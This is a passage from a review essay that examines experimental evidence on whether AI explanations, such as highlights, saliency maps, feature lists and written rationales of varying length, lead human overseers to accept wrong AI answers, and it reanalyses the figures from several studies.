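The rating also doesn't cover the reasoning that connects the question to the answer. The checking model had to decide only whether each highlight marked something important and whether the phrase in the answer matched the one in the question. The answer that gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 could get full marks on both, and its colours would then be as strong as those of a correct answer. Shading may work better for errors like the football one, but only if the checking model detects a missing highlight, and it was told to rate only existing ones.

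### Highlights that are wrong or random

Earlier research gives reasons to expect both the speed and the errors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Ramírez and colleagues found that good highlights saved people time and effort in sorting texts into categories, while poor highlights made them less accurate. Psychologists had also found that students understood a text less well when someone else had highlighted the wrong parts. So poor highlights can do harm even without an AI verdict, because readers who use highlights to choose what to read depend on their quality.

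Highlights can work as a kind of endorsement when the AI also gives a verdict. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019) ran the experiment with genuine and fake hotel reviews that Bansal's group criticised because the AI was so much better than the people. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people about as accurate as telling them that the AI performed well. That statement contains no information about any particular review, so the highlights may also have worked largely by encouraging people to agree with the AI.

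If highlights mainly encourage agreement, meaningless ones might encourage it too. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people who guessed ages from photographs of faces. Most of them also saw a model's guess, and some saw a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The maps were accurate, misleading or random. Accurate maps came from the model that made the guess and tended to mark the eyes, nose, mouth and facial lines. Misleading maps came from a different model, trained to rely on the brightness of the background, and often marked the wall behind the person. Random maps marked patches near the edge of the picture. The guess always came from the same good model, so only the map varied.

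| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and accurate map | 8.0 |
| Guess and misleading map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |

The model's guess clearly helped, but none of the maps made a significant difference to accuracy. Nor did they significantly change how closely people followed the model, even when its guess was poor. Participants were told how to read the maps and asked to take them into account. Yet they rated the random maps an average of 4.71 out of 7 for how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were, compared with 5.37 for the accurate ones. One participant noticed that the model had done a poor job of finding the face, but thought that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

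This result counts against the idea that any highlight will make people follow the AI. It also counts against the hope that highlights will expose a faulty model, because a map highlighting the wall behind someone's head should have warned people. The null result is imprecise, however. The data are compatible with accurate maps drawing people's guesses about one year closer to the model's, and with random maps pushing them about one and a half years further away. Chu and colleagues note that effects of that size would be 30 to 40 per cent of the usual gap between a person's guess and the model's.

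The students may have been more susceptible because they had to read a passage and a page of working to check each answer, and highlights offered a way to read less. People judging age from a face can form their own impression at a glance, whatever the map shows. The 15 seconds that the students saved per answer fit this explanation, but it remains a guess because no experiment has directly compared the two tasks. Bansal's highlights fall between these cases, since they went with short reviews and had mixed effects. All of these participants were laypeople or students, unlike the doctors who use highlights on medical images.

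### Two factors or eight

A short list of factors is sparse in another way, because it shows the reader which few facts the model used. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on such lists with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. They all saw the same predicted price and the same eight facts about each apartment, including its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, its floor area and its distance from the subway.

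The researchers varied two things independently. Some people had a model that used only two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight. Some could see the weight that the model gave each fact, and others could not. For the two-factor model, the visible version amounted to this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

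The formula works well for ordinary apartments and badly for odd ones. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. No buyer would pay an extra $700,000 for two surplus bathrooms, so a sensible estimate would be well below the model's price. Participants gave their own estimates rather than accepting or rejecting the model's, so the measure of overreliance is how close their estimates stayed to the model's price.

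In the first experiment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). Whether the model used two factors or eight made no detectable difference (p = 0.29). A second experiment repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The effect of visible weights was stronger (p < 0.001), and the effect of the number of factors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports that average estimates for the odd apartment in the first experiment ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million across the four groups that had a model, so even the most sceptical group made only a modest correction.

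A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the two-factor model valued it at $1.19 million. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, which is overreliance in the strict sense. Seeing the model's weights made estimates even less accurate. However, people who saw the weights did not stay measurably closer to the model's price for this apartment, so the evidence is less consistent than for the invented apartment.

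On ordinary apartments, people's average error was $331,000 without the model and between $232,000 and $248,000 with it. As designers hope, people who saw the short visible list were best at predicting the model's estimates, with an average error of $132,000, compared with $261,000 for those who saw all eight weights. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped, and they were no better at catching its mistakes.

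In the first experiment, people with the short visible list rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with eight factors and hidden weights, but their estimates were no closer to the model's. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence disappeared.

### Why visible weights might matter more than the length of the list

The other two experiments narrow down the cause. In the third, people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before seeing the model's predictions, then revised their estimates. Showing the weights no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the price of the odd apartment (p = 0.85). In the fourth, which used only the two-factor model, half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw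 the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price. With the warning, the weights had no significant effect, and people corrected the model more whether or not they could see the weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that visible weights probably overload people with information, so that they overlook an apartment's strange layout. This explanation fits one result from the first two experiments, where people who saw all eight weights were the worst at estimating prices for ordinary apartments. It fits the fourth experiment less well, because the display had only two weights and a constant, yet people still overlooked the strange layout of a 350-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

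Alternatively, the formula may direct attention to the facts it contains. These apartments have an unusual number of bathrooms for their number of bedrooms, but the two-factor formula doesn't include bedrooms. Someone who checks the calculation will find that three bathrooms at $350,000 each do come to $1,050,000. The festival problem was similar, in that each number was where the display indicated, but the model had used the numbers incorrectly. The experiments weren't designed to separate this explanation from overload, and both may be true.

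The results give little support to the idea that a list misleads because it is short. When people could see the weights, the shorter list was better for ordinary apartments. For odd ones, the length of the list mattered far less than whether the weights were visible. The evidence on large errors comes from only three odd apartments, all with too many bathrooms, so other kinds of mistake might give a different result.

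These lists also differ from most of the short lists that overseers see. The two-factor list was complete because the model used only two facts. A display that shows the three largest SHAP scores out of forty leaves out 37 factors that also affected the prediction, and one of them may be the reason it is wrong. None of the four experiments tested an incomplete list. The closest evidence is cited in the published version of the apartment study. Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use two interpretability tools, SHAP and InterpretML, and found that they over-trusted and misused both. Overtrusting an explanation is different from accepting a model's wrong answers, though it could easily lead to that.

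### Short lists that are mostly false

A short list can also be untrue. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) studies concept bottleneck models, which classify a picture in two steps. To identify a bird, such a model first scores named features, such as "red bill" or "white belly", and then chooses a species using only those scores. Because readers prefer a handful of features to hundreds, many developers force the model to use just a few for each picture. They often present this sparsity as evidence that people can understand the model.

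Panousis and Marcos compared models on bird photographs that people had already labeled for the presence or absence of 312 features. Two of their models show that sparsity guarantees little.

| | Features learned from human labels | Features estimated by a general image-and-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds identified correctly | 77% | 76% |
| Features left out | 97% | 96% |
| Features listed per picture | about 11 | about 14 |
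| Listed features that are really present | 54% | 18% |

The two models are equally accurate and give lists of similar length, but typically only two or three of the 14 features the second model lists apply to the bird in the picture. It still identifies most birds because it has learned to use the feature labels to encode other information. If it lists "red bill" for a bird with a grey bill, the identification is probably still right, but the reason shown to the reader is false.

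To capture this difference, the researchers define a score called Clarity. It is the harmonic mean of sparsity (S, the share of features left out), precision (P, the share of listed features that are present) and accuracy (A, the share of pictures classified correctly):

Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP)

A harmonic mean is low whenever any of its parts is low. The first model scores 0.72 and the second only 0.38, though they are almost equal in sparsity and accuracy.

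The next test was whether the score matches people's reactions. Fifty participants each saw 30 cases, with the listed features and a number for how strongly each feature counted for or against the model's choice. From this alone, they rated how likely the model was to be right on a five-point scale. The average rating for each model was the measure of trust. Sparsity had a correlation of 0.63 with trust, which was not significant (p = 0.09), while Precision had a correlation of 0.94 and Clarity 0.97. On this evidence, trust depended much more on whether a list was true than on how short it was.

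The p-values imply that the correlations are based on only eight models, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The researchers also report that sparsity has no effect on trust once they control for Clarity, but sparsity is one of the three components of Clarity, which limits what this result can show. The study measured stated belief, not whether people accepted particular wrong answers, so it can't provide a false acceptance rate.

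It does suggest that people pay attention to the quality of an explanation when they have nothing else to go on. The participants here had only the explanation, and they responded strongly to whether the features were right. Chu's participants could also see the face and the model's guess, and whether the map made sense barely mattered to them. Most overseers are in the position of Chu's participants, because they can see an answer and are free to ignore the explanation.

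People responded to the quality of the list, but they showed no sign of putting more trust in the more accurate models. Across the eight models, the correlation between trust and accuracy was −0.47, though with so few models a negative correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

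## Are short rationales more misleading than long ones?

Written rationales are the most direct test of whether brevity misleads. Unlike highlights and lists, which give a reader fragments, a rationale gives an argument, so an experimenter can show some people a short argument for an answer and others a longer one. Four experiments since 2024 have compared language-model rationales of different lengths, and together they give little support to the idea that shorter ones mislead more. The largest found that one paragraph of reasons did about as much harm as three. Another found that longer explanations made people more confident. Only the smallest found short texts worse than somewhat longer ones, and in that experiment the longest texts did almost as badly as the shortest.

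### One reason or three

For *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants could consult ten past hiring decisions. They decided whether to hire the candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

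For the first 20 candidates, participants had the same information as the AI. For the next 20, they also saw a personality-fit score, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. This score carried more weight than either of the others in the formula that set the right answers, so seeing it often gave participants good reason to overrule the AI.

About 250 people saw only the recommendation, 250 saw it with brief reasoning, and 252 saw it with extensive reasoning. The recommendations came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its raw reasoning was too long to read in the time available, so for the extensive version a language model condensed it into three paragraphs, each with a separate reason for the recommendation. The brief version kept only the first reason and the final decision. In Chen and colleagues' example, the brief version has about 60 words and the extensive one about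 180.

That example concerns a candidate with the lowest education score and a middling experience score, whom the AI recommends rejecting. The brief version cites someone with the same experience and much better education whom the company once turned down. The extensive version adds two more reasons, but also mentions someone with good education and even less experience whom the company hired. This second case might make a careful reader wonder how much weight the first precedent deserves. The brief version leaves it out, much as the paralegal's display left out the schedule.

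Even so, the two versions had nearly the same effect:

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, knowing personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When people knew something the AI didn't, brief and extensive reasoning each made them agree with the AI about 4 points more often (p < 0.001 for both). The accuracy gain from what they knew was also 2.0 points smaller with brief reasoning (p = 0.042) and 3.2 points smaller with extensive reasoning (p = 0.002). The 1.2-point difference could easily be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if brevity were the problem.

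Chen and colleagues report agreement without separating right recommendations from wrong ones, but their figures still allow an estimate of how many errors people accepted. There are only two possible decisions, so anyone who accepts a wrong recommendation decides wrongly and anyone who rejects one decides rightly. Let R be the share of all decisions in which people accept a right recommendation, W the share in which they accept a wrong one, and E the AI's error rate. Then

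agreement = R + W

accuracy = R + (E − W)

and subtracting one from the other gives W = ½(agreement − accuracy + E). If the AI was wrong equally often in both halves of the experiment, the change in W is half the change in agreement minus half the change in accuracy.

| Change once people knew personality fit | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | −11.5 | −8.7 | −9.0 |
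| Accuracy | +18.2 | +16.2 | +15.0 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, per 100 decisions | −14.9 | −12.5 | −12.0 |
| Right recommendations accepted, per 100 decisions | +3.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

The extra information reduced accepted errors by about 15 per 100 decisions when people saw no reasoning, and by about 12 when they saw either one reason or three. Acceptance of correct recommendations rose by about the same amount in every group. So the harm from reasoning was that it led people to accept errors they would otherwise have caught, and one reason had about the same effect as three. If the AI's error rate did change between the halves, all three estimates would shift by the same amount, so the differences between them would stay the same.

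This is the best available evidence on the title question, but it compares one tidy argument for the recommendation with three. The instructions for the extensive version asked for three reasons that support the decision, and those for the brief version ruled out any conclusion like "difficult to decide". Raw reasoning from such models often includes false starts and reversals. Participants saw none of these, so the experiment can't show whether a polished short rationale misleads people more than an untidy long one.

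*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found a similar pattern for sources. People rated answers with one or five citations as more trustworthy than answers with none, but they did not rate answers with five significantly higher than answers with one. The researchers had expected trust to rise with the number of citations. They suggest that one well-chosen citation may be enough to satisfy a reader, and a single reason may work the same way.

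### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did find an effect of length, but people trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, which is the opposite of what the worry about crisp explanations predicts. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 answers from a language model and estimated the probability that each was right. The questions included exam questions in subjects such as physics and short-answer trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all far weaker than the models of 2026.

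The researchers prepared nine versions of the explanation for each answer, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with three lengths. They set no limit for the long explanations and told the model to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, while the shortest versions had a median of 9 words. Different people saw the same question with different versions, so one format could not end up with all the hard questions.

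Steyvers and colleagues found that people gave higher probabilities to answers with long explanations than to those with short ones, and higher probabilities to short explanations than to bare statements. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, was 25 for long against short and more than 100 for short against bare. This is strong evidence that the differences exist, but Bayes factors don't measure how large they are.

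The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, which is moderate evidence that the two don't differ. Under the equal-width model of signal detection theory,

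d′ = √2 × z(AUC),

so the two values correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25. People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones at either length. Longer text raised their confidence in both kinds.

Part of that poor performance came from the design, because the experimenters assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of whether the answer was right. People therefore took seriously a cue that was unrelated to accuracy. In a companion experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, AUC was still low, between 0.59 and 0.60. Participants also knew little about the exam subjects. With GPT-3.5's help they got 51 per cent of those questions right, while the model alone got 52 per cent.

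It isn't clear why length affected Steyvers' participants but not Chen's. Chen's brief version was already about twice as long as Steyvers' short one and contained a complete argument, so most of the persuasive effect may come from the first fifty words or so. Chen's participants had also made their own decision before they saw any reasoning, and could check it against ten past cases, whereas Steyvers' participants had little except the text to judge by. The measures also differed, and a probability rating can detect a rise in confidence too small to change a hiring decision.

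Length is a bad reason to trust a response. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong responses from a range of reasoning models and found that the wrong responses were longer for nearly all the models. Those responses were the models' own working, not explanations written for a reader. Still, someone who trusted those models more when they wrote more working would have tended to trust the wrong responses more.

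Readers also respond to qualities that affect length, such as detail and clarity. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two responses they found more trustworthy. Many chose the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. A writer can therefore make a response more persuasive by adding detail, which usually takes more words, or by making it clearer, which often takes fewer.

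In conversation, length seems to matter less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI advisers who tried to persuade people of an answer. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and people judged the AI more persuasive. But the number of messages had no detectable relation to whether the persuasion worked. This was an exploratory analysis, and AI and human advisers differ in many ways besides the length of their messages.

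### A middle length that may have helped

Short texts did badly in only one experiment, reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare each judged 15 answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. A typical question asks whether a short statement about free speech depends on a certain assumption. GPT-5 had written each answer as a step-by-step analysis with a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight of the answers were right and seven were wrong.

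The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words. Friedman and colleagues sorted them into thirds by length and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly. For wrong outputs, the figures were 25 per cent for short texts, 54 for medium and 31 for long. Subtracting these from 100 gives the false acceptance rates:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
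| Wrong outputs accepted | 75.5% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| 95% interval for wrong outputs accepted | 58–87% | 29–64% | 51–83% |

A drop of 30 points between short and medium texts would be a very large effect if it were real. Friedman and colleagues call the medium length a potential "sweet spot" and suggest that designers limit output length unless a user asks for more, but they have too few data to support this. There were only seven wrong outputs across the three lengths, an average of just over two per length, so a single unusually easy question could produce the whole result. The intervals are also wide, and those for short and medium texts overlap.

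The main problem is that explanations of different lengths were for different questions, which a larger sample of people wouldn't have fixed. The researchers used whatever length GPT-5 produced, so nobody saw a short and a medium version of the same answer. Their statistical model lets each question have its own difficulty, but with two or three wrong outputs in a category, it has little data to estimate this from. They recommend that future studies use versions of each output at fixed lengths, such as 50, 100 and 150 words, and keep the information the same.

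The errors were also unusual because the researchers left GPT-5's reasoning alone and planted the error in the conclusion, so the last line contradicted everything above it. Some participants noticed, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Kim's self-contradicting explanations had a similar flaw, and people accepted 70 per cent of those too. It's worrying that people with the right reasoning in front of them so often accepted the opposite conclusion. But most wrong answers come with reasoning that leads to them, and an experiment that plants errors only in the last line can't show whether a longer rationale helps people find a bad step.

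### Summaries, full traces and arguments on both sides

AI companies usually show a summary of a model's reasoning trace, so the comparison that matters most for their products is between the summary and the trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) made that comparison using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem.

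DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace, supplied the answers. Each participant saw eight, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw the answers in different formats:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the full trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued in up to 250 words that the answer was right
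- the answer and a for-and-against explanation, with up to 250 words on each side

Palod and colleagues give an example in which a model evaluates an integral. In the trace, the model states a rule for simplifying the integral, checks whether the rule always holds, derives it again and then works through the integration line by line. The summary states the rule as a fact and replaces the integration with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". The answer was right, but if the model had made a mistake in those calculations, nobody could have found it from the summary.

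There is some evidence that readers miss such gaps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people reasoning with errors planted in it and found a low detection rate for errors of omission. One explanation the paper offers is that readers supply a missing step themselves without noticing. On that basis one would expect summaries to get more wrong answers past people than full traces do. They didn't:

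| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues also report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, which is the correct acceptance rate. When half the answers are wrong, these give the false acceptance rate by another route:

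false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the one-sided explanation, this is 0.750 × 0.438 / 0.562, or about 58 per cent. The same calculation gives about 55 per cent for the full trace, 53 for the answer alone, 52 for the summary and 47 for the for-and-against explanation. These differ from the published rates by at most about one percentage point, which is enough to reverse the order of the full trace and the answer alone.

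A reversal like that matters little because the differences are small compared with the noise. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the standard error of the difference between two rates is about 7 points, or more given that each person judged several answers. The summary's 3-point advantage over the full trace is not evidence of a real difference on its own, and even the 11-point gap between one-sided and for-and-against explanations could be chance. The clearest effect is on right answers, which people accepted about 14 points more often with a full trace or a one-sided explanation than with neither.

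Perhaps the summary did no extra harm because few participants could have checked the integration even if they had seen it. Results for participants who knew more might settle this, but they are mixed. On problems that participants said they could solve immediately, they judged 79.2 per cent of answers correctly with the summary and 63.6 per cent with the full trace. On problems that they thought they might solve given time, they judged 51.8 per cent correctly with the summary and 61.7 per cent with the trace. Palod and colleagues conclude from the second result that people with partial knowledge of a subject are the most likely to be misled by a succinct explanation. This still needs testing, because the study had only 200 judgements per format, divided among three levels of familiarity. The same group did even worse with no explanation, at 47.4 per cent.

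### Why "false trust" ranks the formats differently

The paper's main claim is that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with showing the answer alone. Its own measure of false trust gives the opposite result:

| | False trust | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% (highest) | 54.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 58.0% (highest) |
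| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| Full trace | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| For-and-against explanation | 40.9% (lowest) | 46.9% (lowest) |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that is

false trust = false acceptance rate / (false acceptance rate + correct acceptance rate)

The share of accepted answers that are wrong can fall without people catching any more errors, if they accept more right answers. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who see only the answer accept about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so 47 per cent of what they accept is wrong. With a one-sided explanation, they accept 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones. That is four more wrong answers, but the share falls to 44 per cent because they also accept 14 more right ones.

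A customer who sees only the accepted answers cares what share of them is wrong. An employer who hires an overseer to stop errors needs to know the false acceptance rate, which is the share of errors that get past. By that measure, one-sided explanations look slightly worse than no explanation and full traces look about the same, though neither result is distinguishable from chance. Palod and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the answer alone produced the most false trust. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but all five groups had that limitation.

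People's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was higher with all four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone, and marginally highest with the full trace. So the claim that for-and-against explanations are the only format that "genuinely improves" this ability doesn't hold up either. With both for-and-against explanations and the summary, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, though the margin was smaller for the summary. The paper describes this as true only of for-and-against explanations.

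The for-and-against format still looks best for an overseer. It had the lowest false acceptance rate and close to the best sensitivity, and people were less lenient with it than with full traces or one-sided explanations. It was also up to twice as long as the one-sided version, so the content of the extra words seems to matter more than their number. In the integral example, the arguments against the AI's correct answer were mostly mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve a result. Objections that vague may be easy to dismiss, which could be why people still accepted two thirds of the right answers. Each group had 25 people, so the format needs a larger trial before anyone relies on it.

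Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83 per cent of cases, people said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, against 56.5 per cent for the full trace. Yet a different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, without access to how the answer was produced. People accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they found the full trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8 per cent, against 66.7 per cent).

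### Earlier work with doctors, and the cost in time

*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015), a small study from before language models, suggested that fuller explanations might be more misleading than sparse ones. In the study, seven clinicians used a mock-up of a system for diagnosing balance disorders, in which none of them specialized. They considered up to eight fictional patients each, and about half the suggested diagnoses were wrong. Four of the clinicians saw every fact associated with a diagnosis, including the patient's history, symptoms and test results. The other three saw only the test results.

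Clinicians with the full list accepted 11 of 15 wrong diagnoses (73 per cent) and 12 of 13 right ones. Those with the shorter list accepted 7 of 12 wrong diagnoses (58 per cent) and 9 of 12 right ones. Acceptance of both right and wrong diagnoses was therefore higher with the full list, and Steyvers and colleagues later found the same pattern for confidence. The numbers are far too small for a statistical test, and acceptance varied more between individuals than between formats. Two of the four clinicians with the full list accepted every diagnosis they saw, as did one of the three with the shorter list.

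The clinicians' comments are more useful than the counts. One who saw the full list deferred to the system, saying, "The system knows more than me." Those who saw only test results concluded that the system had ignored the patient's history, which they would have considered first. The short list made them suspicious because they knew what a complete one should contain, whereas the paralegal didn't know what the lease's schedules might say. Bussone and colleagues also consider that suspicion a drawback, since it led clinicians to reject three correct diagnoses.

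*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that adding lines to an explanation made people much slower to use it but had much less effect on their accuracy. A follow-up with six experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), found that the delay depended on what made the explanation complex. People were faster with a few long lines than with a larger number of simpler ones, so word count is unreliable even as a measure of effort.

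Marusich and colleagues found that people took longer to decide after reading persuasive explanations, but their average accuracy stayed the same, so more time doesn't necessarily mean more scrutiny. If people catch no more errors with a long rationale than with a short one, the short one has the advantage of taking less time to read.

### What the designs can tell apart

These results are hard to combine because "short" means a different length in each study. Steyvers' short explanations had about 25 to 35 words and Chen's example about 60, while Palod's summaries could be as long as 250. Friedman's longest text, at 150 words, would have been one of the shorter ones in Palod's experiment. What counts as short may also depend on the task, since a hiring decision based on two scores needs less explanation than an integral.

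None of the five studies varied length while keeping the content the same. Chen and colleagues came closest because they shortened the long version to make the brief one, but this also removed two reasons. In the other studies, the longer text had more facts, had more steps or addressed a different question. An opposite effect of content could therefore have masked an effect of length. For example, a longer rationale might be more persuasive because of its length, but its extra content might also give people more chances to spot a mistake.

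On present evidence, whether an answer comes with a rationale seems to matter more than whether that rationale has 60 words or 180. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found more false acceptance with explanations of up to 180 words. Where length did have a measurable effect, in Steyvers' experiment, the longer text inspired more confidence. A short rationale that omits the step that would expose an error could still be worse than a long one that includes it, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

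| Study | What it varied | Direction found |
|---|---|---|
| Bussone and colleagues, 7 clinicians | All the facts behind a diagnosis, or test results only | More wrong and more right diagnoses accepted with the fuller list; too few cases to test |
| Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people | Median length of 9, 24–34 or 64–115 words | Longer explanations raised confidence; no better at telling right from wrong |
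| Chen and colleagues, 752 people | No reasoning, one reason or three | Both kinds of reasoning raised agreement and reduced the benefit of people's own knowledge; no clear difference between them |
| Friedman and colleagues, 24 people | Outputs of 42–150 words, sorted into thirds | Fewest wrong outputs accepted at medium length; short and long similar; different questions at each length |
| Palod and colleagues, 125 people | Answer alone, summary, full trace, one-sided or for-and-against explanation | Summary and full trace similar on wrong answers; one-sided highest and for-and-against lowest, within chance |

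## Why would a brief explanation lower scrutiny, and when might it raise it?

The experiments on length found little consistent harm from brevity. Brevity may matter little, or it may have several effects that offset each other. There are at least five ways a brief explanation might change how carefully people check an answer, and each implies a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

| Possible mechanism | Prediction |
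|---|---|
| Easy reading feels like truth | With the same content, people accept more wrong answers when the explanation is easier to read |
| Any reason will do | An empty reason raises acceptance about as much as a real one |
| Missing steps hide errors | People notice a missing step less often than a false one, and accept more wrong answers when the faulty step is missing |
| Length looks like competence | Padding an explanation without adding reasons makes people accept more wrong answers |
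| Checking becomes cheap | People accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation makes checking easier, especially on hard tasks |

### Ease of reading and length

Psychologists call how easily people take something in "processing fluency". If readers mistake that ease for a sign of truth, they will find a crisp sentence more believable than a clumsy one with the same content. None of the length experiments varied ease of reading by itself. The nearest evidence comes from Palod and colleagues, whose participants judged fewer answers correctly when they found the full reasoning trace helpful. But a helpful text isn't always easy to read, and people may have called the trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

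The idea that people take length as a sign of competence seems to predict the opposite, and Steyvers' participants did become more confident as explanations grew longer. The two ideas conflict only if short texts are easier to read. A long explanation in plain words can be easier than a short, dense one, so both could be true. But more detail doesn't always increase trust. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes a 2016 study by Kizilcec of an automated grading system, in which explaining the grading procedure tended to raise students' trust but adding the details of the calculation lowered it.

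### Does any reason count as a reason?

The idea that people respond to the mere presence of a reason goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues. A researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the researcher gave the empty reason of having to make copies. When the favour was larger, the empty reason no longer had an effect but the real one still did, so people may respond to empty reasons only when they have little cause to pay attention.

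Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea on an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in IT planned a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of ten in each of the groups that saw a supposedly empty explanation or a real one. Nine of the ten people with the empty explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with two of the ten who saw no explanation. Eight of the ten with the empty explanation also felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, although the app had told them nothing about it.

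However, the supposedly empty explanation included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, based on the algorithm's calculations. All four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. People who saw no explanation weren't given that promise, so the difference in choices may come from the promise rather than the presence of a reason. The difference between none and four out of ten could also be chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). And salad wasn't clearly wrong, because the mother wanted to avoid it only if that made little difference to her weight.

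Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites one study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they raised trust only when people thought a human had given them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither real nor random explanations raised stated trust, and explanations lowered it for the most accurate classifier. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that rules, pictures and text all raised stated trust, but all three were real explanations, so the result doesn't show whether empty ones would too.

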